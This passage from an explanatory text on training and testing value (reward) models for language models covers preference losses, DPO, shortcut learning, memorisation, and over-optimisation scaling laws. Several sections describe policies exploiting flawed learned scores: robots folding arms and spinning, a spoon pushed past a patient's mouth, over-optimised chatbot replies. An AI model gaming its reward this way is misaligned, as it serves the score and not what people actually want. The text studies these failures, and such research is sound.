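A rater now picks A over B. The only difference between them is that B has more of the first feature, so training lowers that feature's weight, say to 0.2. A's score falls to 0.2 and B's to 0.4. A now trails B by 0.2 instead of 0.5, which is closer to the rater's preference, but A has also dropped below C. The rater's choice of A would therefore cause a system choosing between A and C to pick C.

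In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) prove that if developers add a vote for A over B with a very small weight to a model they have already fitted, refitting it will not lower A's score relative to B's. The proof covers Bradley-Terry losses with smooth scoring functions, under some technical conditions. It does not guarantee that A's own score won't fall. They found a sufficient condition that would guarantee this, but it is so demanding that they think language models are very unlikely to meet it.

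In another experiment, six Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters were trained, and the scores were checked before and after each training step. A training step sometimes lowered the chosen reply's score and sometimes raised the rejected reply's. These models were policies trained directly on comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in a separate value model.

Fageot and colleagues worry that a person who sees a favourite's score drop will stop answering honestly. But the drop can be correct. If the first feature is flattery, and the rater chose A, the less flattering of two flattering replies, then a reply with no flattery should probably rise relative to both. The drop is a mistake if the rater picked A for some other reason that the model had no feature for.

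A model that gives each option its own independent score doesn't have this problem, but it can't generalise, so an option that nobody has compared gets a score of zero. Fageot and colleagues prove that some models can avoid the problem and still generalise. One example gives each online video a score made up of a part shared by its channel and a part of its own. In simulations, this model needed fewer comparisons than one with independent scores to reach the same accuracy. Replies to moral questions aren't already grouped the way videos are grouped into channels, so it is unclear how far the result would help a value model built on a language model.

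### Margins

The basic loss treats a slight preference and a strong one alike. One alternative is to require a minimum gap, called a margin:

loss = −ln σ(score of the chosen reply − score of the other reply − margin)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists adding a margin among the standard modifications to the Bradley-Terry loss. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) explains that a value model should learn the distance between two replies' scores as well as their order. If raters recorded how much better one reply was, developers can set a larger margin for "significantly better" than for "slightly better", but they then have to assume that different raters mean the same thing by those words.

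A margin also changes what a gap between scores means. For the pair on which 80% of raters chose A, a margin of 1 on every comparison increases the best-fitting gap from 1.39 to about 2.15, which the ordinary formula would convert to a 90% preference. Anyone who wants probabilities from such a model has to recalibrate its scores first.

### Combining several scores

A value model can have several outputs, each trained to score one quality, and a rule for combining them. The simplest rule is a weighted sum, which assumes that a gain on one quality can always make up for a loss on another, at the same rate for every prompt.

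*ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rate replies on ten safety rules, such as respect for privacy, and sets the weight of each rule without further training. Rules whose ratings were spread more evenly over the scale (higher entropy) were worse at predicting which reply people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another. *ENCORE* therefore gives higher-entropy rules less weight, and reports better results on a standard safety benchmark than with equal weights or a single Bradley-Terry score.

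Ten rules are not many, and low entropy alone doesn't make a rule useful. A rule that gave every reply full marks would have zero entropy and so the largest weight, but it could never separate two replies. Their theorem is about accuracy. It shows that training gives almost no weight to a rule that fails to rate the better reply higher, but it doesn't deal with this case.

Wang and colleagues combine scores differently. They subtract the reference reply's score, apply the logistic function and take the logarithm:

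u = ln σ(score − reference score)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(score − reference score) is the probability that a rater prefers the reply to the reference, so u is the logarithm of that probability. If judgements of the different qualities are independent, the sum of the values of u is the logarithm of the probability that the rater prefers the reply on every quality.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two replies. One has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities, while the other has a 45% chance on the first and a 99% chance on the second.

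| Reply | Sum of ordinary scores | Chance of being good on both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% and 90% | 4.39 | 81% |
| 45% and 99% | 4.39 | 45% |

The ordinary scores tie because an excellent result on one quality makes up for a poor result on the other. After the transformation, the balanced reply is clearly ahead. The transformation also reduces the reward for slightly improving a good reply. When a reply's chance of beating the reference rises from 99% to 99.9%, ordinary scores raise its probability relative to its alternatives about tenfold (with τ = 1), while transformed scores raise it by only about 1%.

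In experiments on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, this method beat the best weighted sum at every distance from the reference policy. The judge was a larger value model trained on the same kind of data, so the result would be more convincing with human evaluators. The prompt-specific reference was essential. Subtracting it without the logarithm made no difference, and using the logarithm with the same reference for every prompt made the results worse.

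The weakest assumption here is that raters judge danger and helpfulness independently. A rater who finds a reply dangerous may well call it unhelpful for the same reason, and the sum then includes the same objection twice.

### Scores implicit in a policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues in 2023, doesn't train a separate value model. It starts from the standard objective, average score minus τ times the KL divergence. The policy that maximises this objective gives each reply a probability proportional to

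π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/τ)

Solving for the score gives

r(x, y) = τ × ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a constant for the prompt

A reply's implicit score is therefore high if the policy is more likely to write it than the reference policy is. The constant is very hard to compute, but it cancels when we subtract the scores of two replies to the same prompt. Developers can put the remaining difference into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy directly on the comparisons. In the dementia example with τ = 1, a policy that has moved from even odds to an 82% chance of B has an implicit score gap of ln(0.82/0.18), or about 1.5, which is the gap we started with.

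This method relies on the Bradley-Terry model and treats the policy as if it were already the best one for some score. The score's level for each prompt is still arbitrary. Since only the ratio of probabilities matters, training can widen the gap between two replies' scores without making the preferred reply more common. Suppose a policy initially writes reply A 10% of the time and reply B 5% of the time, and training reduces these to 8% and 1%. With τ = 1, the implicit gap is now ln 0.8 − ln 0.2, or 1.39, which fits raters who choose A 80% of the time. But the policy writes A less often than before, and the 6 percentage points that A and B lost have gone to replies that nobody compared with either.

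With unanimous labels, the DPO loss keeps falling as B's probability approaches zero. A variant called IPO keeps the gap between A and B from growing without limit by using a squared loss that pulls it towards a fixed target, but the target doesn't determine whether A becomes more common or B becomes rarer.

DPO does not require a separate value model. Developers can still rank new replies by comparing each reply's probability under the trained policy with its probability under the reference policy, but these implicit scores tend to generalise less well than those of a separate value model.

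## Testing the score on cases unlike its training data

Developers usually test a value model on comparisons they set aside before training. These held-out comparisons come from the same raters, prompts and chatbots as the training data, so anything that predicted the raters' choices in training also predicts them in the test, even if it wasn't why the raters made those choices.

Suppose every pair about the father with dementia compares a long, kind reply with a short, blunt one, and raters pick the kind one 82% of the time. A value model with one feature for kindness and one for length fits this perfectly whenever the two weights add up to 1.5, so the comparisons don't show how to divide that total between kindness and length.

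| Weight on kindness | Weight on length | Held-out pairs: chance that long and kind beats short and blunt | New pairs: chance that short and kind beats long and blunt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0 | 82% | 82% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 82% | 50% |
| 0 | 1.5 | 82% | 18% |

Testing on held-out pairs from this dataset could not distinguish the three models. If the developers also penalise large weights, they get the middle model, which gives the same score to a short, kind reply and a long, blunt one.

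Features in real data rarely coincide so closely, but they can still mislead. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, counted how often the preferred reply was the longer one in six preference datasets. It was longer 59% of the time in Anthropic's helpfulness data and 34% of the time in RAIL, a dataset about responsible behaviour by AI systems. Always picking the longer reply would therefore do better than chance on the helpfulness data but much worse than chance on RAIL.

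A feature that predicts choices without being a reason for them is called a shortcut or a spurious correlate, and relying on one is called causal confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) mentions a well-known example from CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. An agent can learn to run right instead of to get the coin, and its behavior in the normal game would look the same either way.

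### High accuracy and failing robots

Causal confusion is hard to prove in a value model trained on moral judgements, because nobody knows the true value. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, avoided this problem by using simulated robots whose true reward they had written. A program labelled which of two clips of behaviour had the higher true reward. The researchers fitted a small network to 52,326 such comparisons and tested it on pairs of clips it had never seen. They then trained one policy on the learned score and another on the true reward.

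| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success after training on the learned score | Success after training on the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned score was higher for the failing policy than for the successful one, so the failures came from the score and not from the policy's training.

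In the feeding task, almost every clip showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance. The two match in front of the face, but the signed difference is negative behind the head, so the score kept rising as the robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth. In the reaching task, the clips with high reward happened to show the joints moving slightly faster, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

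Removing inputs that didn't affect the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot. This didn't help with feeding, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position, which the network needed. A developer can't always fix a shortcut by deleting a feature, since a relevant feature in the wrong form can be just as harmful.

Missing inputs also caused failures. When the scoring network couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon neatly to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the network could observe everything relevant. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so that information was necessary for the score but not for the policy.

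Held-out accuracy did little to predict these failures. Tien and colleagues simulated raters who chose with some randomness, and others who skipped pairs in which both clips were poor. Networks trained on these labels were at least as accurate on held-out pairs as networks trained on perfect labels, but the robots trained with them behaved far worse. Some networks with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5% that were trained on less data.

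The experiment shows that a score can pass a large, clean held-out test and still be badly wrong about the task. It doesn't indicate how often a value model built on a language model goes wrong, because the networks were tiny. Training a policy on the score is also a harsher test than applying the score to new cases, because training pushes the policy toward behavior that the score mistakenly rates highly.

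### What a value model memorises

With real raters, one way to find out what a model has learned in general is to compare its predictions on a pair it trained on with its predictions on the same pair when it didn't. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, did this for PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment, which supplied about 58,000 and 137,000 pairs. They drew 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset and trained a value model on each, starting from a language model with 1 billion parameters. Every pair was in the training data of 20 models and absent from that of the other 5. They split the data by rater, so no model was tested on someone whose other choices it had learned from. For each pair they then calculated

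memorisation = average probability of the rater's choice when the model had seen the pair − average probability when it had not

If the 20 models give the rater's choice a probability of 0.95 on average and the other 5 give it 0.35, the memorisation score is 0.60. The models could fit that choice when trained on it but couldn't have predicted it from the other comparisons. A score near zero can mean that the models predict the choice well with or without training on it, or that they never learn it, so Verhoeven and colleagues also examined the two averages separately.

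Next, they described each reply with 84 features, such as its length, its emotional tone and whether it complied with the request, and added the datasets' information about raters and chatbots. A small network predicted the memorisation scores from the differences between the two replies and facts about the rater. It accounted for 39% of the variation in scores in PRISM and 33% in Community Alignment. The researchers then estimated how much each feature contributed to the network's predictions.

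#### Easy pairs

The models memorised pairs with a clear winner more than close calls. For PRISM pairs seen in training, the models gave the rater's choice a much higher probability when the gap between that person's ratings of the two replies was larger. For unseen pairs, the size of the gap made little difference except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation because a model should ideally handle obvious cases by general rules and memorise only the difficult ones.

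Part of the PRISM result may come from the training method. The loss for that dataset included a margin based on the difference in ratings, so training treated these pairs differently from the start. Community Alignment has no such ratings, so the researchers estimated preference strength from different people's answers to the same prompt. This estimate was the best predictor of memorisation in that dataset, which makes the finding more credible, but only about 2% of conversations began with a prompt that the researchers who built the dataset had supplied.

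#### Which chatbot wrote the reply

In PRISM, the best predictor of which reply a rater preferred was which of 21 chatbots had written each one. The value models didn't have this information, but chatbots have recognisable styles, and the models gave higher scores to replies from chatbots that people generally liked. When a rater preferred a reply from an unpopular chatbot, models trained on that pair predicted the choice fairly well, but models that hadn't been trained on it did much worse.

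This shortcut is partly reasonable, since better chatbots tend to write better replies. It fails when a good chatbot makes a mistake, or when a new one copies the style of a popular one without its accuracy. It also can't help compare two replies from the same chatbot, which a developer needs to do when training a single policy.

#### When the rater joined

In Community Alignment, the models predicted unseen choices much less well for raters with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these raters' command of English or in the topics they raised. But unlike the other raters, almost all of them came from a second recruitment wave, which the dataset's creators had organised to include more people with less education.

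Education and recruitment wave overlap so closely that the data can't separate them. Verhoeven and colleagues treat the wave as an accident of how the dataset was built, but these raters may have wanted different things from a chatbot. If they did, predicting their choices badly would be a serious failure for a harmony model. They made up only about 14% of the raters, so a model could fail in this way and still do well on average.

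#### Length and compliance

When a model had not seen a pair, its predictions depended more heavily on simple features, above all on whether one reply was longer or more complex. It had to memorise the pairs that didn't fit these patterns. In PRISM, the pairs with the most memorisation often had a very short preferred reply, sometimes a single word. Similarly, the models generalised well when the rater preferred a reply that did what the user asked, but badly when the rater preferred a refusal. They also did worse on unseen pairs in which only the preferred reply accepted the user's framing without question.

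Another group of PRISM pairs got intermediate probabilities whether or not they were in the models' training data. Some of these pairs included replies that took a side on politically charged topics, where the right prediction depends on the rater.

#### How far the findings go

Verhoeven and colleagues trained their models for three passes through the data, so the models probably memorised more than a typical value model would. Accuracy on unseen pairs was highest after one pass, at 65% for PRISM and 72% for Community Alignment, compared with 63% and 69% after three. The individual scores are noisy because only five models per pair were used to measure unseen performance. The feature analysis finds associations, so it can't prove that a model used length or style to reach its score. A smaller rerun on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model gave much the same results with slightly more memorisation,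 but much larger models might differ.

### Moving to another dataset

A more direct test is to train a model on one dataset and have it predict the choices in another. Le and colleagues did this with three datasets about helpfulness: HelpSteer3, Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, and UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. The next table gives the accuracy of value models built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on each dataset's own labels.

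| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic's data | Tested on UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic's data | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 scores 18 points lower on Anthropic's data than on HelpSteer3. Only part of that drop is a failure to generalise. The choices in Anthropic's data are harder to predict, perhaps because the labels are noisier, and even a model trained on them gets only 72.6%. Training on HelpSteer3 instead of Anthropic's data lowers the score on Anthropic's data by about 12 points.

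All three datasets are supposed to measure helpfulness, but they differ in their prompts, their labelling instructions and the chatbots that wrote the replies. They also differ in length, with preferred replies averaging 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's data. Le and colleagues say their experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

Their main interest was weak-to-strong learning, in which a small model trained on the original labels supplies the labels for a larger one. This setup imitates a future in which people supervise systems more capable than they are. With labels from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer3, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 75.7% on HelpSteer3 but only 54.4% on Anthropic's data, barely better than guessing.

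Most of the students' shortfall came from the change of dataset, not the weak labels. Across all the dataset pairs, including three datasets about harmlessness and a second family of models, the students trailed a model trained directly on the target dataset by 6.4 points on average. Models trained on the wrong dataset with its original labels trailed by 5.2 points.

Held-out accuracy on HelpSteer3 was also a poor guide to which method to use, because the method that scored higher there scored lower on Anthropic's data. A variant that encouraged the larger model to make confident predictions lowered its HelpSteer3 accuracy to 71.9% but raised its accuracy on Anthropic's data to 61.0%.

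Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on one dataset overwrites general features the language model already had. Their method, Anchor, penalizes the model when its internal features for a reply move too far from those of the original language model. It raised accuracy to 77.6% on HelpSteer3 and 61.2% on Anthropic's data. These gains fit their explanation but don't prove it, and the penalty didn't always help. When they repeated the experiment with Qwen models, the larger model scored 2.6 points lower on Anthropic's data than the small model used to train it.

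### When the right answer depends on the request

A good value model also has to change its ranking when the user wants something different. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with 1,097 sets of four replies to the same question. The replies differ in style, for example in how formal, technical or detailed they are. Each reply is paired with a version of the prompt for which it is the best of the four. In a set about the meaning of "armed robbery", the user asks for a precise legal definition in one prompt and an explanation for a teenagers' safety workshop in another.

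With this design, a model can't beat chance by ranking the replies in the same order for every prompt. Such a model would put the right reply first for exactly one prompt in four. Its accuracy on pairs would be 50%, because the right reply would win all three of its comparisons when it is the one the model ranks first, two when it is ranked second, one when third, and none when last, for a total of 6 out of 12.

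Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a value model trained on AI-curated data, was the most accurate of the 24 models on pairs, at 69.97%. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model, was the best at picking the right reply out of four. It ranked all four replies in one answer and put the right one first 49.27% of the time. The Skywork model nearly matched it, at 49.16%. If the Skywork model's errors on the three pairs in each set were independent, it would have picked the right reply only 34% of the time, so its mistakes must cluster on certain prompts.

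Zhou and Li also worded each prompt in three ways and checked whether the full ranking of the four replies stayed the same. The ranking stayed the same 58% of the time for the Skywork model and 16% for Qwen3-235B. Consistency alone is weak evidence of a good ranking, because a model whose rankings didn't depend on the prompt at all would be perfectly consistent.

The results cover style, not morality. The safety questions look dangerous but are harmless, and Zhou and Li removed refusals, so the models had to judge tone and level of detail. Language models wrote all the replies and the tailored prompts, and people checked a fifth of the sets. Still, following an explicit request for a style should be easier than noticing an unstated moral difference between two situations.

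### Why implicit scores can depend on the exact words

RMGAP tests a value model and a DPO policy from the same project, Tulu 3, both built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The value model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly. The DPO policy's implicit score, which compares a reply's probability before and after training, ranked 55.4% correctly.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, show that an implicit score can identify good replies even when its policy can't write them. This contradicts one proposed explanation, that an implicit score is harder to learn because the policy must learn to do both. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Implicit scores separated correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more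 often than ordinary value models, although the policies behind them couldn't produce any correct routes.

Their own explanation concerns words. Suppose a policy starts a reply with one of four words, and raters prefer "yes" to "no":

| First word | Probability before training | Probability after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 40% | 76% |
| No | 40% | 10% |
| Certainly | 10% | 7% |
| Hardly | 10% | 7% |

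Here training has raised the internal score of "yes" by one unit and lowered that of "no" by one. "Certainly" and "hardly" have lost the same proportion of their probability, so their implicit scores are equal, even though "certainly" means much the same as "yes" and "hardly" is close to "no". Razin and colleagues prove that this happens in general when replies are one token long and training doesn't change the network's features. Under those conditions, an implicit score does no better than chance on words it hasn't trained on. An ordinary value model can do better because it uses features to score replies, and words with similar meanings tend to have similar features.

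With longer replies, implicit scores can do worse than chance, because raising the probability of one wording can lower the probability of another that would fit in the same place. Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer four replies that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both kinds of score were perfect on the original replies. After the researchers reworded the replies, ordinary value models were still right every time, but implicit scores were right about 2% of the time.

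That experiment used only eight replies, which makes it easy to learn wording instead of meaning. The researchers also trained both kinds of model on UltraFeedback, a more realistic dataset, and had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test replies or translate them into French and Spanish. Both kinds lost accuracy, but ordinary value models usually stayed ahead. Implicit scores did as well or better on mathematics and code, so their weakness is specific to changes of wording.

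### Leanings from the starting model

Relying on features has its own risk. If the features stay fixed, one comparison changes a new reply's score in proportion to

features of the new reply · (features of the chosen reply − features of the rejected reply)

where the dot means multiplying matching features and adding up the results. The features come mostly from the pretrained language model. If that model represents thrift and selfishness in similar ways, a vote against a selfish reply can also lower the score of a thrifty one, though no rater has judged thrift. In this way a value model could inherit a leaning from text that its raters never read.

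The results from Le and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters. With weak labels on HelpSteer3, the Llama model was more accurate than the Qwen model on HelpSteer3 itself (75.7% vs. 72.7%) but less accurate on Anthropic's data (54.4% vs. 59.4%). However, the small models that supplied the labels also came from different families, so the starting model wasn't the only difference. Accuracy also doesn't measure which way a model leans. A method such as Anchor, which keeps features close to the original, would presumably preserve unwanted leanings along with useful knowledge.

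To check for leanings inherited from pretraining, developers can build value models from several pretrained models, train them all on the same comparisons, and have them score replies to moral questions that the comparisons don't cover. Where the models disagree, at least some of their scores reflect something other than the raters' choices. Agreement is weaker evidence that the scores follow those choices, because language models learn from much the same text and may share the same leanings.

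### A test procedure

The tests below are for a value model that will score moral advice, but most apply to any value model. They need to be planned before training, because a topic can't be held out once the model has trained on it.

Developers can leave one topic, such as rationing ventilators, out of the training data and train on everything else. They should then train a second model that includes some comparisons on that topic, and test both on the same new pairs. As in the experiments on helpfulness, the difference between their scores shows how much unfamiliarity hurts performance, while low scores for both suggest noisy labels, real disagreement or missing information. The topic will be less unfamiliar if the training data include related cases, such as choices about who should receive a kidney.

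The same method works for rater groups and for the chatbots that wrote the replies, which Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out. Each group needs enough pairs. At an accuracy of about 70%, a test with 200 independent pairs has a margin of error of about 6 points, which could easily hide a 5-point loss. With 1,500 pairs, the margin is about 2 points. Many answers from a few raters provide less information than the same number from different people.

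One test is to reword a case without changing its meaning and check that the scores keep their order. The prompt and the replies should be reworded separately, since a model may be sensitive to only one of them. This test would catch errors like Delphi's change of verdict on genocide. People should check the reworded versions before the model scores them, because a paraphrase can change the moral question without its author noticing.

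To test whether irrelevant features affect the score, developers can vary them independently of kindness. For the dementia question, they can write four replies: kind and long, kind and short, blunt and long, and blunt and short. Comparing the scores of the short, kind reply and the long, blunt one distinguishes the three models at the start of this section. Developers can do the same with tone, formatting and the style of a particular chatbot.

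Developers also need to test **small changes that should alter the ranking**, because a model could pass the last two tests by not responding to any change. Suppose the father, on a clear-headed day, made his son promise never to lie to him about his wife. Many raters might then prefer a gentle but truthful reply. Developers should collect new human judgements on the changed case rather than guess the ranking.

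A value model is calibrated if raters choose the reply it favors about as often as it predicts. For example, when it gives a reply a 70% chance of being chosen, raters should choose that reply about 70% of the time. Developers should check calibration separately for each held-out group.

| What goes wrong | What it suggests | What to do next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy falls on a new topic | The training data don't cover the considerations that matter there | Collect comparisons on that topic |
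| Accuracy falls for one rater group | The group wants different things, or its data differ in some other way | Ask its members for reasons and consider separate scores |
| Accuracy falls for a new chatbot | The score relies on the style of familiar chatbots | Collect pairs in which both replies come from the same chatbot |
| Rewording changes the ranking | The score depends on particular words | Add paraphrases, and compare an implicit score with an ordinary value model |
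| The longer or more polished reply wins regardless of content | The score relies on a shortcut | Add pairs in which the shortcut points the wrong way |
| A relevant change has no effect | The model lacks the information or hasn't learned to use it | Check the input before collecting more data |
| Predictions are too confident | Gaps between scores are too large | Rescale them using new human choices |

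Miscalibration is the easiest of these problems to correct if it is the same on every topic. Suppose raters make the predicted choice only 70% of the time when the model gives it a 90% chance. A 90% chance corresponds to a score gap of 2.20 and a 70% chance to a gap of 0.85, so dividing every score by 2.6 would fix these pairs without changing any ranking. But if family advice needs a divisor of 1.2 and medical rationing needs 2.6, no single divisor will work for both, and an untested topic may need a different one. Even a perfectly calibrated score can be useless, because a model that gave each answer in every randomly ordered pair a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't rank anything.

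## What happens as a policy is pushed towards higher scores

A test set is a fixed list of replies, whereas optimisation searches for new replies that score well. The search usually improves the policy at first, but leads to over-optimisation if it goes on long enough. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Finding the turning point with human raters would be expensive. Successive versions of a policy differ only slightly, so researchers would need many new judgements for each version they checked.

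### A gold model in place of raters

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a value model of 6 billion parameters, the gold model, and defined its score as the true value of a reply. They had the gold model pick the better of two replies 100,000 times, then fitted smaller value models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the other 10,000 for testing. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each small model and used the gold model to check whether the replies actually improved.

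They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the reference policy. Two formulas described the average gain in true value:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

Roughly, α sets how fast the true value rises at first, and β sets how strongly errors in the learned score reduce it. Both depend on the value model and the optimisation method. The second formula can't be right very close to d = 0, because its slope becomes infinite there.

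For best-of-n, the divergence follows from the number of drafts:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This assumes that no two drafts get the same score. For four drafts it gives 0.64 nats, more than the 0.46 nats in the dementia example, where the chatbot could write only two different replies.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2. (These values are invented to show the shape of the curve.)

| Drafts (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in true value |
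| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, with about 1,400 drafts. Sixteen drafts give nearly 80% of that peak gain. At d = 5, the chosen replies are no better on average than a single draft. Reaching d = 5, or 25 nats, would take about 200 billion drafts, so nobody would get that far with best-of-n.

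Training has no such natural limit, because each step starts from where the last one ended. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the formula for reinforcement learning gives a gain that peaks at d = 2.7, a KL divergence of 7.4 nats, and falls to zero at d = 7.4, or 55 nats. Whatever the coefficients, the gain reaches zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-n.

Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different shapes, so a good fit to the same data would be weak evidence for them. They chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 drafts, and it predicted the results well when they then ran the experiment with up to 60,000.

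The curve is smooth only when averaged over many questions. One of the questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 drafts, the system picked "A sponge", the right answer. With 100 drafts, it picked a reply about a tornado, which raised the learned score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000 drafts, it picked a reply about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55. That is higher than the sponge's score, although few people would think the pothole reply was better.

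### What moves the peak

Larger value models were safer to optimise against. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size of value model, while β fell steadily as the models grew. With α = 1, for example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak gain from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, value models of every size did little better than guessing. Collecting new comparisons helped more than training on the same ones again. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. A model trained on 2,000 comparisons had a loss of 0.686 on held-out pairs, and four passes through those 2,000 lowered it only to 0.684. A single pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

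The size of the policy had little effect on over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its true value peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between learned and gold scores was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. They don't claim that their systems could deliberately manipulate a value model, and they warn that the curves may not hold for systems that can.

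The result on the KL penalty is the most surprising, since nearly every RLHF method includes one. At any given distance from the reference policy, policies trained with the penalty had higher learned scores than those trained without it, but their gold scores were not measurably higher. The penalty kept the policy from moving as far, which had much the same effect as ending training earlier, so a developer who knew when to stop could have done without it. Gao and colleagues say this finding may be especially sensitive to the training settings, and they didn't test many.

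KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement, because a policy can change in ways that affect neither the learned score nor the true value. A limit of 10 nats could therefore be too loose for best-of-n and too tight for reinforcement learning. At equal learned scores, the two methods' curves looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

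The study's main weakness is its gold model. The experiment measures the damage from a learned score that doesn't match its labels, but real labels can also fail to match what people want, as when hurried raters approve wrong answers. The gold and learned models also came from the same family of language models, so they may have shared mistakes that a person would catch. Both problems suggest that the danger with human raters is greater than these curves show. The failure of Reflection AI's first recipe for conversational training shows that the pattern also occurs outside experiments with gold models.

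### The same curve without a value model

Policies trained with direct preference optimisation and related methods can still over-optimise, even though there is no separate value model to exploit and the policy doesn't search for high-scoring replies during training.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used three methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC, which differ in the shape of the loss) and seven strengths of the KL penalty. Instead of a gold score, they used GPT-4 to compare each model's summaries with those in the dataset.

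As the policies moved further from the reference policy, their win rates rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, most policies peaked after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model began to get worse almost immediately. IPO was the least affected, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline.

The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with a typical error half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well, so the study is stronger evidence for the hump than for either equation.

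The usual training statistics did not reveal the decline. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit score predicted which policy would write the best summaries. Length explains part of the decline. In the smaller models, a reply's implicit score depended more heavily on its length. However, correcting for length during training didn't remove the rise and fall in quality, and may have made it worse.

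This kind of training can also move probability to replies that no rater has seen, and it can move more the longer it runs. This explains how a policy can get worse without exploiting a value model. It also means the similar curves may have different causes.

### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues could show that more comparisons help, but they found no neat formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a paper from September 2026, propose one. They prove that in a simplified model the gain in true value can never exceed

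σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence, in nats. The true values of all possible replies are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Only a fraction p of those replies suit any given prompt.

The formula takes the smaller of two limits. Both rest on the fact that the best of N independent draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. Moving K nats from the reference policy allows about as much selection as picking the best of e^K drafts, so the gain is at most σ√(2K).

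The other limit comes from the data. Each comparison involves two replies, so M comparisons give information about at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. With no information about the other replies, we can only expect them to be average. No method can therefore do better than picking the best of about 2pM replies. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of using an average reply instead.

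| Comparisons (M) | Data limit on K, p = 1 (nats) | Highest possible gain, p = 1 | Data limit on K, p = 0.01 (nats) | Highest possible gain, p = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | 7.1 | 3.77σ | 2.6 | 2.26σ |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 4.45σ | 5.3 | 3.26σ |
| 300,000 | 13.3 | 5.16σ | 8.7 | 4.17σ |

With p = 1, increasing the dataset from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the highest possible gain by only 37%, and doubling a dataset of 150,000 raises it by less than 3%. With p = 0.01, going from 600 to 300,000 raises it by 84%, because a small dataset then contains very little that is useful for any one prompt.

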